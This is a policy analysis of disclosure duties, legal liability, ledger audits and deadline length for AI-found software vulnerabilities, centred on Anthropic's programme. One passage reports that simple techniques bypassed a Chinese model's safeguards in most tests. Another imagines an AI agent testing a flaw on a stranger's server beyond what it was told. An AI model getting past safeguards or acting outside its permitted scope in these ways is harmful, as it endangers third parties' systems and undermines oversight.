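| Attackers use a flaw in the company's own app | Report it to the national team and ENISA, and tell affected users | September 2026 |
| The company finds a flaw in a library inside its app | Tell the maintainer, deal with the flaw in the app and share any fix | December 2027 |
| The company finds a flaw in a library that only its internal systems use | None | – |
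| The company finds a flaw in a library it does not use | None, though it may report the flaw voluntarily | – |
| A manufacturer uses the company's model to search its own product | None; the manufacturer has the duties | – |
| The company gives a project money or occasional patches | Probably none, unless its support makes it a steward | December 2027 |

Anthropic scans many projects that it uses itself, so some of its reports may become compulsory in December 2027. Outsiders will struggle to tell which ones, because the Act requires manufacturers to list their products' components but not to publish the list.

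It is also unclear who counts as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains in *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* that the Commission did not clearly exempt companies that give only incidental support. Supplying an occasional patch hardly amounts to keeping a project viable. An organisation that took over abandoned software, as Akrites promises to do, would be more likely to count as a steward.

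Legislators who wanted to cover finders could borrow much from the rules for importers and distributors. From December 2027, these companies must tell a manufacturer "without undue delay" when they become aware of a flaw in its product. They face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover, although they did not write the faulty code. They do earn money from the product, which a finder normally does not. But a company that has confirmed a flaw knows far more about the danger than a distributor that has only heard of it, and telling the maintainer takes little work compared with repairing the code.

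### The American order and the bills in Congress

The United States has relied on voluntary co-operation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm what it found, set priorities for repairs and help distribute patches. AI companies could choose whether to take part. The order does not require anyone who finds a flaw to report it to the government or to a maintainer, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

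A separate part of the order invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials could use that access to learn what a model can find, but maintainers would not learn from it which flaws the model had already found.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, twelve days late. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle brings federal agencies together with infrastructure companies and open-source organisations, which the government did not name. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Officials should have settled both questions before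 asking anyone to hand over unfixed flaws.

Congress is considering three larger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers concern whether a model is safe to release, not how soon its owner should warn curl about a memory error.

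The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A hospital might have a claim if an AI agent crashed its server while testing a suspected flaw. But if a manager left a confirmed flaw in the queue, it would be hard to call the delay an action of the model.

### Liability for five months of silence

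Without a specific duty, victims have to rely on general law. Suppose a company confirms a critical flaw in a free compression library on 1 February. Its reviewers are busy, and by 1 July it still has not told the maintainer. Criminals find the same flaw and use it to shut down a hospital and a parcel company. The hospital postpones an operation, and the patient suffers an injury.

Delays like this are plausible. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its early pace, though many would never need a report. Garrity also describes an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

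The patient, the hospital and the parcel company could each sue the finder for negligence. In the United States or England, they would have to show that the finder owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss the law compensates.

They would probably fail to establish the duty. Courts in both countries seldom make anyone pay for failing to protect a stranger from a danger that somebody else created, and the finder neither wrote the faulty code nor attacked the hospital. One exception is the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But that duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and an AI company has no such relationship with criminals it does not know.

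The claimants' best reply is that the finder volunteered to scan the library. Courts sometimes expect people who take on a protective task to do it with reasonable care, especially if others relied on them or ended up worse off. The hospital would struggle to show reliance, because it had probably never heard of the scan. Gold Eagle could make such a claim easier. If the clearinghouse asked other finders not to scan the library because one company was already doing so, that company's delay could leave users worse off than if it had never started. The claim would also be stronger if the criminals had stolen the finding from the company, because its poor security would then have helped cause the attack.

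Even with a duty, the claimants would have to prove that an earlier report would have prevented the harm. Serious flaws are usually fixed in about two weeks, so a fix might well have appeared in February. The hospital would then have to show that it would have installed the fix by 1 July. A hospital that updates its computers every month could probably show this, but one that took months to install the patch that stopped WannaCry would find it difficult.

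The finder could argue that the criminals caused the harm. This defence would be awkward for Anthropic, which cited the growing risk that others would find the same flaws when it shortened its deadlines. The parcel company's claim would also be harder to win because courts are much more cautious about compensating for lost revenue than for physical injury.

Other legal routes look little better. A customer that paid for a scan could sue under its contract, but the contract may cap damages. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads the public, but Anthropic promises only to aim to notify maintainers as soon as possible, and OpenAI says nobody may rely on its policy.

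The patient may have a stronger claim against the manufacturer of the hospital's equipment, if the equipment contained the library. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, and for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free software that volunteers supply outside any business. A manufacturer can sometimes argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that is harder to argue once an AI model has discovered it. The manufacturer might therefore have to compensate the patient even though it knew nothing about the flaw, while the company that had known for five months paid nothing.

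### Liability for publishing on day 30

Now suppose the finder reports the flaw promptly, but the maintainer is a volunteer who needs 45 days to repair it. The finder refuses to wait and publishes a full analysis on day 30. On day 33, criminals use the analysis to attack the same hospital and parcel company.

The claimants have a stronger case this time because the finder made the attack easier. People can owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a foreseeable risk, even if somebody else commits the crime. Causation would be fairly easy to prove if the criminals had copied test code from the finder's analysis, but much harder if they had been using the flaw before day 30. A hospital that had ignored a published workaround might lose some or all of its damages.

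The dispute would then be about whether publication was reasonable. Early in 2027, the claimants could call an expert to testify that 90 days had long been the convention, but in 2028 the finder could reply that Google gives everyone 30 days. Courts often look to an industry's usual practice when they decide what reasonable care requires, so the AI companies' own rules could help excuse them. A finder would have a better defence if it had recorded why it refused an extension and had published no test code that defenders did not need.

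An American company could also invoke the First Amendment, which strongly protects the publication of truthful information about matters of public concern. A person who knowingly gives a criminal instructions for a planned attack can still be liable, but an analysis written for defenders and available to everyone is very different. In an American court, this defense could well defeat the claim even if the judge thought the deadline harsh.

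The maintainer would have few grounds to sue unless the finder had broken a promise, for example by agreeing in writing to wait two more weeks and then publishing the flaw early.

General law therefore gives a cautious company an incentive to keep flaws to itself. The company takes some legal risk when it publishes a flaw and hardly any when it leaves one in its queue, even though publication at least gives users a warning they can act on. A statute could correct this by penalising unexplained delay in telling the maintainer and protecting companies that publish on a schedule they announced in advance.

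### Would companies stop looking?

New duties could discourage companies from finding or confirming flaws. If a time limit started when a person confirmed a flaw, a company could most easily avoid a fine by confirming fewer flaws. It might also search only the software of paying customers, who can agree to limit its liability.

The time limit should therefore start earlier for the most dangerous findings. When a model rates a candidate critical and has reproduced the attack, the company could have 45 days either to review it or to offer it to the maintainer unreviewed. Regulators should punish unexplained delays rather than honest mistakes about severity. Under the European Act, anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to the authorities without taking on extra obligations, and the report alone does not increase that person's liability. Legislators could give the same protection to finders who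 report to maintainers.

Prosecution is a greater threat to independent researchers than a missed deadline. The European Union only encourages its member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers since 2023, but they must notify its national cybersecurity centre and may not publish without the centre's consent. Under a 2022 policy, the US Justice Department instructs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but the policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

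Executive Order 14409 adds some uncertainty by directing the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A researcher who studies open-source code on her own machine hasn't broken into anyone's computer, but an AI agent told to confirm a flaw might test it on somebody else's server. She would then have to convince a prosecutor that she had not intended the agent to do that.

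A good safe harbour (a rule that shields people who meet set conditions) would protect anyone who tests only systems they own or have permission to use, reports flaws promptly to the maintainer and publishes them on an announced schedule. It should cover lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Large finders could earn the same protection by meeting their legal duties, which would give them a reason to support the law.

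### Small finders and government databases

Duties could also favour the largest companies. Anthropic and Google can pay lawyers to check deadlines and keep records, while a two-person security firm might stop reporting flaws, which would leave the big finders with even more influence. The law should therefore apply only above a threshold, perhaps 500 reported flaws a year. The European Act similarly exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A threshold would let a small firm leave a critical flaw unreported, but a firm with ten findings is unlikely to have a five-month queue.

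A more serious fear is that a government database would become a list of targets. The European system reduces the danger by requiring reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already knows. But the national team that receives a report normally forwards it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale, which could create 26 more copies. The team can delay this for security reasons, including an unfinished coordinated disclosure. In rarer cases, most of the details can also be withheld from ENISA.

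Voluntary reports go through the same platform, so an AI company that sent it every confirmed flaw would create the list that critics fear. A legal duty to tell the maintainer doesn't require such a list. A regulator could check compliance from the date the company confirmed each flaw, the severity rating and the date of the report, without learning how any of the attacks worked. For example, it could see from these records that a company had taken 150 days to report a critical flaw.

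## How much one company decides, and whether outsiders can check

Sceptics have figures to support the view that no single finder decides very much. If they are right, appeal panels and legal duties would be excessive. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic. The catalogue had gained 93,450 records that year, so Anthropic's share was about 0.5 per cent. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws.

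VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity began the count in April because Anthropic had announced thousands of serious flaws with little evidence. He searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own publications, and read advisories by hand to catch credits the searches might have missed. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that his list of exploited flaws is broad enough to include everything in CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack.

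### What half a per cent measures

A share of all CVE records counts every record equally, so a flaw in OpenSSL counts the same as one in a plug-in with forty users. The total also includes the thousands of routine bug fixes to which the Linux kernel's developers assign CVE numbers each year. Anthropic's public list is short, but it includes OpenSSL, nginx, PostgreSQL, the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, and runc, which starts the containers that much of the world's server software runs in.

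The records are also concentrated in a few projects. Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic listed publicly on 2 November, 37 concern wolfSSL, LibreOffice or the remote desktop program FreeRDP. Anthropic and its partner Calif found about 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities that wolfSSL fixed in its April release, so Anthropic's share of the world catalogue mattered little to wolfSSL's staff that spring. At curl, by contrast, other finders reported most of the year's confirmed vulnerabilities.

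A better measure, which nobody has published, would be Anthropic's share of the serious flaws reported to each of, say, the 500 most widely used projects.

Garrity's count also leaves out most of what Anthropic has sent to maintainers. By 2 November it had made 5,087 reports, more than eleven for every CVE record he found. Some maintainers ship a fix without an advisory, others decide that a report describes an ordinary bug, and many flaws are still inside their disclosure windows. One record can also cover several flaws. In May the security company Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVE records covering 75 issues after scanning its own products with Mythos, according to flyingpenguin, a blog critical of Anthropic's claims. If every one of the 5,087 reports had produced a CVE record, Anthropic's share would still have been only about 5 per cent, so the sceptics are right that most known flaws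 come from other sources.

Flaws found by Anthropic's partners are harder to count. In May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high and critical flaws. By then it had sent open-source maintainers only 1,596 reports. Confidentiality agreements stopped the partners from publishing their findings until Anthropic relaxed the terms, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. These flaws add little to Anthropic's power over maintainers, though, because a partner that searches its own product sets its own timetable.

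The most serious omission from the CVE catalogue is the flaws that Anthropic has found but not reported. A CVE record normally appears only after a finder has told somebody about the flaw, so the catalogue doesn't record a decision to leave a confirmed flaw in the queue.

The low number of attacks is ambiguous too. Attackers may have ignored these flaws because they were not worth the trouble, or because maintainers fixed them first, which was the purpose of the programme. One of the two exploited flaws, in the website publishing program Ghost, was plainly worth an attacker's time because it let anyone read a site's database without an account. Someone would have to study each of the other 440 flaws, and how widely people had installed the fixes, to tell how many were worth attacking.

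### How far the ability has spread

Sceptics also argue that Anthropic's model, Mythos, is not exceptional. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote that it was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and that the press had uncritically repeated the company's claims. In June the security firm AISLE claimed that its own AI tools beat Mythos in several tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

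Open-weight models matter more to this argument because anyone can download them and run them on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor or stop what they do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the clearest picture up to the summer. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

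The open models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, later outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

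These comparisons were with models older than Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that they did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by a technology company, points out that CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known bug, which is easier than finding a new one. On ExploitGym, a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks by Z.ai's own figures, compared with 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

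At the end of September, Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a Chinese rival unsafe but less reason to exaggerate how quickly that rival caught up, so the admission is fairly convincing. Mythos Preview's lead had lasted about five months, although Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime.

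Maintainers had already noticed that many people could now find flaws. In April Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security list, said the number of reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said that most were now correct, and that every day different people reported the same bug, possibly after using different tools. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes these remarks. A commentary on the security site Lawfare concluded that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle".

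Anthropic therefore has no monopoly on finding flaws, but finders still have power over maintainers because each new one brings its own queue and timetable. On 18 August, noze counted 2,436 findings in Z.ai's public register, covering 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had published 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. The security company Clouditera had submitted 56 per cent, and laboratories at two Chinese universities had submitted many of the rest. A maintainer of a popular library may now face deadlines from finders in San Francisco, Beijing and several other places. Competition gives maintainers little protection, since they cannot choose which company searches their code.

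More finders weaken Anthropic's power to keep a flaw secret. If five companies know of the same flaw, Anthropic can no longer decide alone whether the maintainer hears about it. But any one of the five can still publish the details without the others' agreement, so the least patient company sets the date for everyone.

### How the ledger works

Outsiders who want to check what Anthropic does with its findings have to start with its disclosure ledger, a public register that contained 7,349 entries on 2 November. The ledger is meant to let Anthropic show later that it had found a particular flaw and had not rewritten the description, without publishing that description before the flaw is fixed.

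The solution is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and the same document always gives the same code. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 512-bit codes, usually written as 128 characters.

Suppose Claude finds a flaw in PostgreSQL. Anthropic writes a file with the project's name, the exact version and location of the faulty code, the severity ratings, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the attack. Anthropic runs the file through SHA-3-512 and publishes only the resulting hash. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the result matches the published hash, the file is the one Anthropic committed to.

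This works because nobody knows how to run the function backwards. An attacker who sees the code could only guess at the file's contents, which is hopeless with a long technical description. Anthropic also cannot swap the file for a better one, because changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and finding another file with the same code would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. Since even a stray space would change the code, Anthropic puts the fields in a fixed order and removes the spaces between them.

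A matching hash shows that Anthropic had the file by the time the hash became public. It does not show that Anthropic had the file any earlier, which is the ledger's greatest weakness. In an early version of its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once a security firm had validated the finding. In May, it also said the hashes would let people prove the date of a commitment, but it has since dropped that claim. In the November version, Anthropic warns that the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed a hash.

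Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, which makes its dates hard to check. The company launched the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until late August. If a hash dated 10 June first appeared in that update, an outsider can confirm only that the file existed by late August. Anthropic could fix this by sending each new hash, on the day it is made, to a public log run by someone else. Browser makers already use such logs to monitor the organisations that issue web certificates.

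A larger gap is that many flaws have no hash at all. By November, outside firms had confirmed 4,147 findings that they had not passed on to maintainers, but the ledger contained only 193 entries for findings still waiting to go out. Even if all 2,073 entries that Anthropic has marked as duplicates or withdrawn were among the confirmed findings, nearly 1,900 would still be missing from the ledger. Some of these are "won't fix" findings that Anthropic may never report, since the ledger now covers only what the company has reported or plans to report. For many real flaws, then, there is no public evidence that Anthropic knows about them. A hospital suing over five months of silence would have to get that evidence through a court.

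Outsiders cannot use the hashes to learn which projects Claude has never scanned or why a report waited for weeks. A hash also doesn't show that a description is true, because a company can commit to a file that contains mistakes. When Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public still has the hash and the date but never learns what the finding was.

### VulnCheck's audits

Garrity has reviewed the ledger repeatedly since it opened. In June he found that it omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD and the only CVE Anthropic had mentioned when it announced Project Glasswing. Ten findings were still hidden after the 90-day deadline, and the ledger did not link many fixed flaws to their CVE records. The FreeBSD flaw is now on the public list, so either Garrity's complaints or Anthropic's own checks led to a correction.

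His November review was much harsher, and several news outlets repeated its figures. The breakdown below comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), with Anthropic's definitions added.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November | Entries | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | The maintainer has the report |
| Marked fixed | 217 | Anthropic's glossary has no definition |
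| Pre-disclosure | 193 | The maintainer does not have the report yet |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings |
| Withdrawn | 419 | For example retracted, already known to others, or replaced after an edit |
| Total | 7,349 | |

The ledger's first two rows add up to 5,083 reports sent, nearly matching the dashboard's total of 5,087.

The ledger lists 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard shows 629 patches. Garrity used the lower figure and wrote that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" since September, although maintainers write the fixes. Over the same period, the number of patches on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and concluded that VulnCheck had made the record look worse by choosing the ledger's "fixed" status as its measure.

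That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain why the figures differ. One possible reason is that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed only when it reveals the details, which it normally held back for 45 days after a patch. That delay could explain why recent patches were missing, but not older ones. All 421 patches that Garrity saw on the dashboard on 8 September were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic may have held back some of the details for longer, or not updated the entries. Poireault asked the company for comment but received no reply before he published.

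The duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, repeat Anthropic's own findings, so they don't show how often outsiders find the same flaws. Garrity was wrong to take them as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. His September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence by identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

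He also doubted that outside firms could be confirming 94.2 per cent of findings as real when so many entries turned out to be duplicates or were withdrawn. Cornelißen correctly replies that the rate covers only findings the firms reviewed and that Anthropic openly includes duplicates in it. Readers will still tend to take "true positive" to mean a new vulnerability that someone ought to fix, which the rate does not measure.

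The rate also rose in an odd way. On 26 August the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 confirmed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November, reviewed findings had grown by 1,368 and confirmed ones by 1,433. Firms cannot confirm more findings than they review, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed rejected findings from the count. Either may be reasonable. But Anthropic, which explains in its notes on changes between updates why three other totals fell, does not mention this discrepancy. That gives Garrity some grounds for suspicion, even though he picked the wrong cause.

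### Disagreement over severity

Garrity's most useful result comes from his September comparison of severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of these findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, so maintainers must have downgraded at least 40 per cent of the findings.

Anthropic reports serious-looking flaws first, so the 91.5 per cent does not show what share of all flaws Claude considers serious. Only some findings have a maintainer's rating, usually in an advisory, and Garrity does not give the size of the sample. Still, the downgrades are hard to dismiss. Maintainers downgraded at least 44 per cent of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, whereas the outside firms in May had downgraded 31 per cent of those they confirmed as real.

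Maintainers may give lower ratings because they know how people use their software, but some may also do so because a critical flaw is embarrassing. Outsiders could tell these cases apart if they saw the CVSS metrics. These are the answers to standard questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account or whether the attack works over the internet, and most published severity scores are calculated from them. Anthropic publishes only the final labels. Garrity asked for the metrics in June, and the ledger still lacked them in September.

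Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Garrity's September review ends with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen runs a small AI service that looks for flaws in open-source software, and contrasts Anthropic's record with the service's 120 findings in 15 projects, all reported and 80 per cent fixed. Anthropic sells the model. These interests are a reason to check their calculations. Anyone can check those based on public figures, and several of Garrity's are correct. Garrity also credits Anthropic with being the first company to face these problems publicly enough for others to examine them.

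In June, Schneier complained that there was "something fishy" about data showing thousands of flaws and almost no patches. Much of that gap arose because patches take time, and the number of patches has since risen more than sixfold. He also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The company has released far more since then, but outsiders still cannot check the parts that matter most, such as the queue.

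### What an independent audit would need to see

| Question | What the public can see | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects did Anthropic search, and which did it pass over? | The names of projects whose disclosure windows have closed | A log of every scan, including those that found nothing |
| How many dangerous flaws are among the unreviewed candidates? | The number of candidates | A random sample for independent testers to check |
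| Why did a confirmed flaw wait? | Nothing for individual flaws | The date of each step, and the reason for any delay as staff recorded it at the time |
| Are the severity ratings sound? | One label from each assessor | The CVSS metrics behind each label |
| Did Anthropic keep its promises to maintainers? | Totals for replies and patches | Its correspondence, including requests that it refused, and the maintainers' own accounts |
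| Is the record complete? | The hashes that Anthropic chose to publish | Raw logs from the scanning system, to compare with the list of candidates |

Most of this would take little effort, because a company running such a programme should be keeping these records anyway. The random sample would take more work. Anthropic had about 31,600 unreviewed candidates in November, and checking 400 of them at random would show, to within about five percentage points, what share were real. The six firms could have done this in roughly three weeks at their autumn pace. Dangerous flaws may be rare among candidates that Claude rated low or medium, so the auditor should take a separate, larger sample of those.

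An ordinary review would be most likely to leave out the last row of the table. An auditor who works only from Anthropic's list of findings can check whether each entry is accurate, but won't notice a missing one. The auditor should instead pick some days at random and check whether every crash and suspected flaw the scanning computers produced on those days reached the list. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from delivery notes in the warehouse and look for the matching invoices.

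An audit could be done without creating another dangerous store of unfixed flaws. The auditors could work on Anthropic's premises, leave the technical details there and publish only totals and conclusions. To examine delays and promises, they could mostly use flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

Anthropic could reasonably pay for the audit, as companies pay for their financial audits. But it should not choose the auditor alone, the way it chose the six firms that now confirm its findings. Open-source foundations could choose the auditor with the CVE Board, as long as nobody from a competing AI company took part. The auditor should also define its terms in advance, starting with "fixed", and apply the same definitions to every large finder, including Z.ai. When noze read Z.ai's register in August, about one in fifty of Z.ai's findings had been revealed there.

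## Whether shorter deadlines protect users

An audit could show whether Anthropic keeps to its deadlines, but not whether the deadlines are the right length. Google and Anthropic are both moving towards 30-day deadlines for serious flaws because they believe that, with AI, flaws no longer stay secret for long. Vendors and maintainers object that short deadlines will make flaws public before anyone has been able to fix them.

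Some maintainers have even less faith in secrecy than the AI companies do. In a public mailing-list thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described private handling of reports as "bursting at the seams" and was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret. Tarreau (2026), the Linux developer who had counted up to ten reports a day, replied that "embargoes now play against security". He now releases fixes without waiting and leaves revealing details out of the accompanying notes. But Tarreau wants to drop embargoes to get fixes out sooner, whereas a finder that publishes on day 30 may do so when no fix exists.

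### What a shorter window can save

Suppose that other people discover a given flaw at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that at least one of them has found it after T days is then:

1 − exp(−rT/365)

In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws in a year. This makes r 0.059, so the chance that outsiders find a given flaw is 1.4 per cent in 90 days and 0.5 per cent in 30. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would therefore make a difference for fewer than one flaw in a hundred. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, r would be 0.69 and the chances would be about 16 and 5.5 per cent, so the same cut would make a difference for about one flaw in ten.

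These figures do not account for repair. Suppose a maintainer with a 90-day deadline would fix a flaw on day 60. If a 30-day deadline gets the flaw fixed by day 30, users avoid a month in which an attacker might have known about it. If the maintainer still needs until day 60, the finder publishes on day 30. Any attacker can then learn of the flaw a month before the fix, and the chance that one knows about it during that month rises from small to nearly certain.

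Total exposure is the number of days on which attackers know about an unfixed flaw. For flaws like this one, the shorter window reduces total exposure only if the share of fixes that miss day 30 is smaller than the average chance, between day 30 and day 60, that an attacker would have known about the flaw anyway.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | In 30 days | In 90 days | Share of late fixes above which the 30-day window does harm |
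|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 94% | 21% | 50% | 29% |

Even if other people found half of all flaws within 90 days, the shorter window would have to speed up at least 71 per cent of the slow repairs to do any good. Many repairs are slow. Vendors took longer than 30 days to resolve two-thirds of the Project Zero reports they had resolved by November 2026.

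The model is crude. It treats everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker, although many are researchers who will report it, so the true limits are lower still. But it also overstates the harm of publication, because attackers ignore most published flaws, and users who know about a flaw can switch off the vulnerable feature or watch for attacks. The model also assumes that a fix is coming. If a project has no active maintainer, waiting 90 days instead of 30 gains nothing, and users need the warning as soon as possible.

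### How often people find the same flaw

RAND estimated how often others independently find the same flaw by studying more than 200 attack tools from a private group that had kept the underlying flaws secret. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, still cites that estimate. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found a much higher rate among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android. Between 15 and 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year, and for Android the share reached 20 per cent within 90 days. The samples probably explain much of the difference, because people who stockpile attacks prefer flaws that others will miss, while a popular browser attracts many researchers who look in the same places.

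Both studies predate AI finders. Anthropic and Google say that rediscovery has become more common since then, but neither has published data to support this. Anthropic wrote in its November announcement that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gave no number, nor did Silvanovich for Project Zero. Both companies could calculate a rate from their own records.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested ten small, cheap models on 95 flaws that the security firm AISLE's AI system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers gave the models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but nothing about the flaws. After four attempts at each flaw, the best model had found 65. All ten models together found 85, and a combination of three inexpensive ones found 70 for $66.

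A real attacker would not know which files to examine, and the experiment cannot show how soon anyone would try. AISLE also sells a scanner, so it has an interest in showing that the largest models are unnecessary. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that only a company with a frontier model could find most of these flaws.

The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of OpenSSL, curl and much other basic software. A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), also used low-level C code. Given the right files, GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the low counts are consistent with the larger test's finding that flaws in C are much harder to find again.

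Maintainers are in the best position to count duplicates, because every honest finder reports to them. Lang, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote that separate groups using AI models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still secret. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same thread that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once, but he gave no time period. If the duplicates came within 90 days, the yearly chance of rediscovery would be about 80 per cent, and a 30-day window would help as long as fewer than 18 per cent of the slow repairs missed it. That rate is based on one developer's impression of one popular project, but it is far above RAND's 5.7 per cent.

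A case in October showed how badly secrecy can fail. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP, according to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the security company Wiz's account of critical flaws it found in PHP. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes. The Hacker News adds that details leaked the day before the release.

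The first attempts came before that leak, so somebody had either found a flaw independently or learned of it from an earlier leak. This supports the finders' view that a secret may not last. But mass attacks began only after the fixes were released and anyone could study them. If the details had been published a week earlier to meet a deadline, those attacks would probably have started before there was a fix to install.

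More people are searching for flaws, but this does not by itself prove that rediscovery is rising. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. They will often find the same flaws if software contains a limited number, but most will find different ones if it contains a vast number. The review found no sign that flaws were running out in the code it could date. Serious flaws at least ten years old were being found 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

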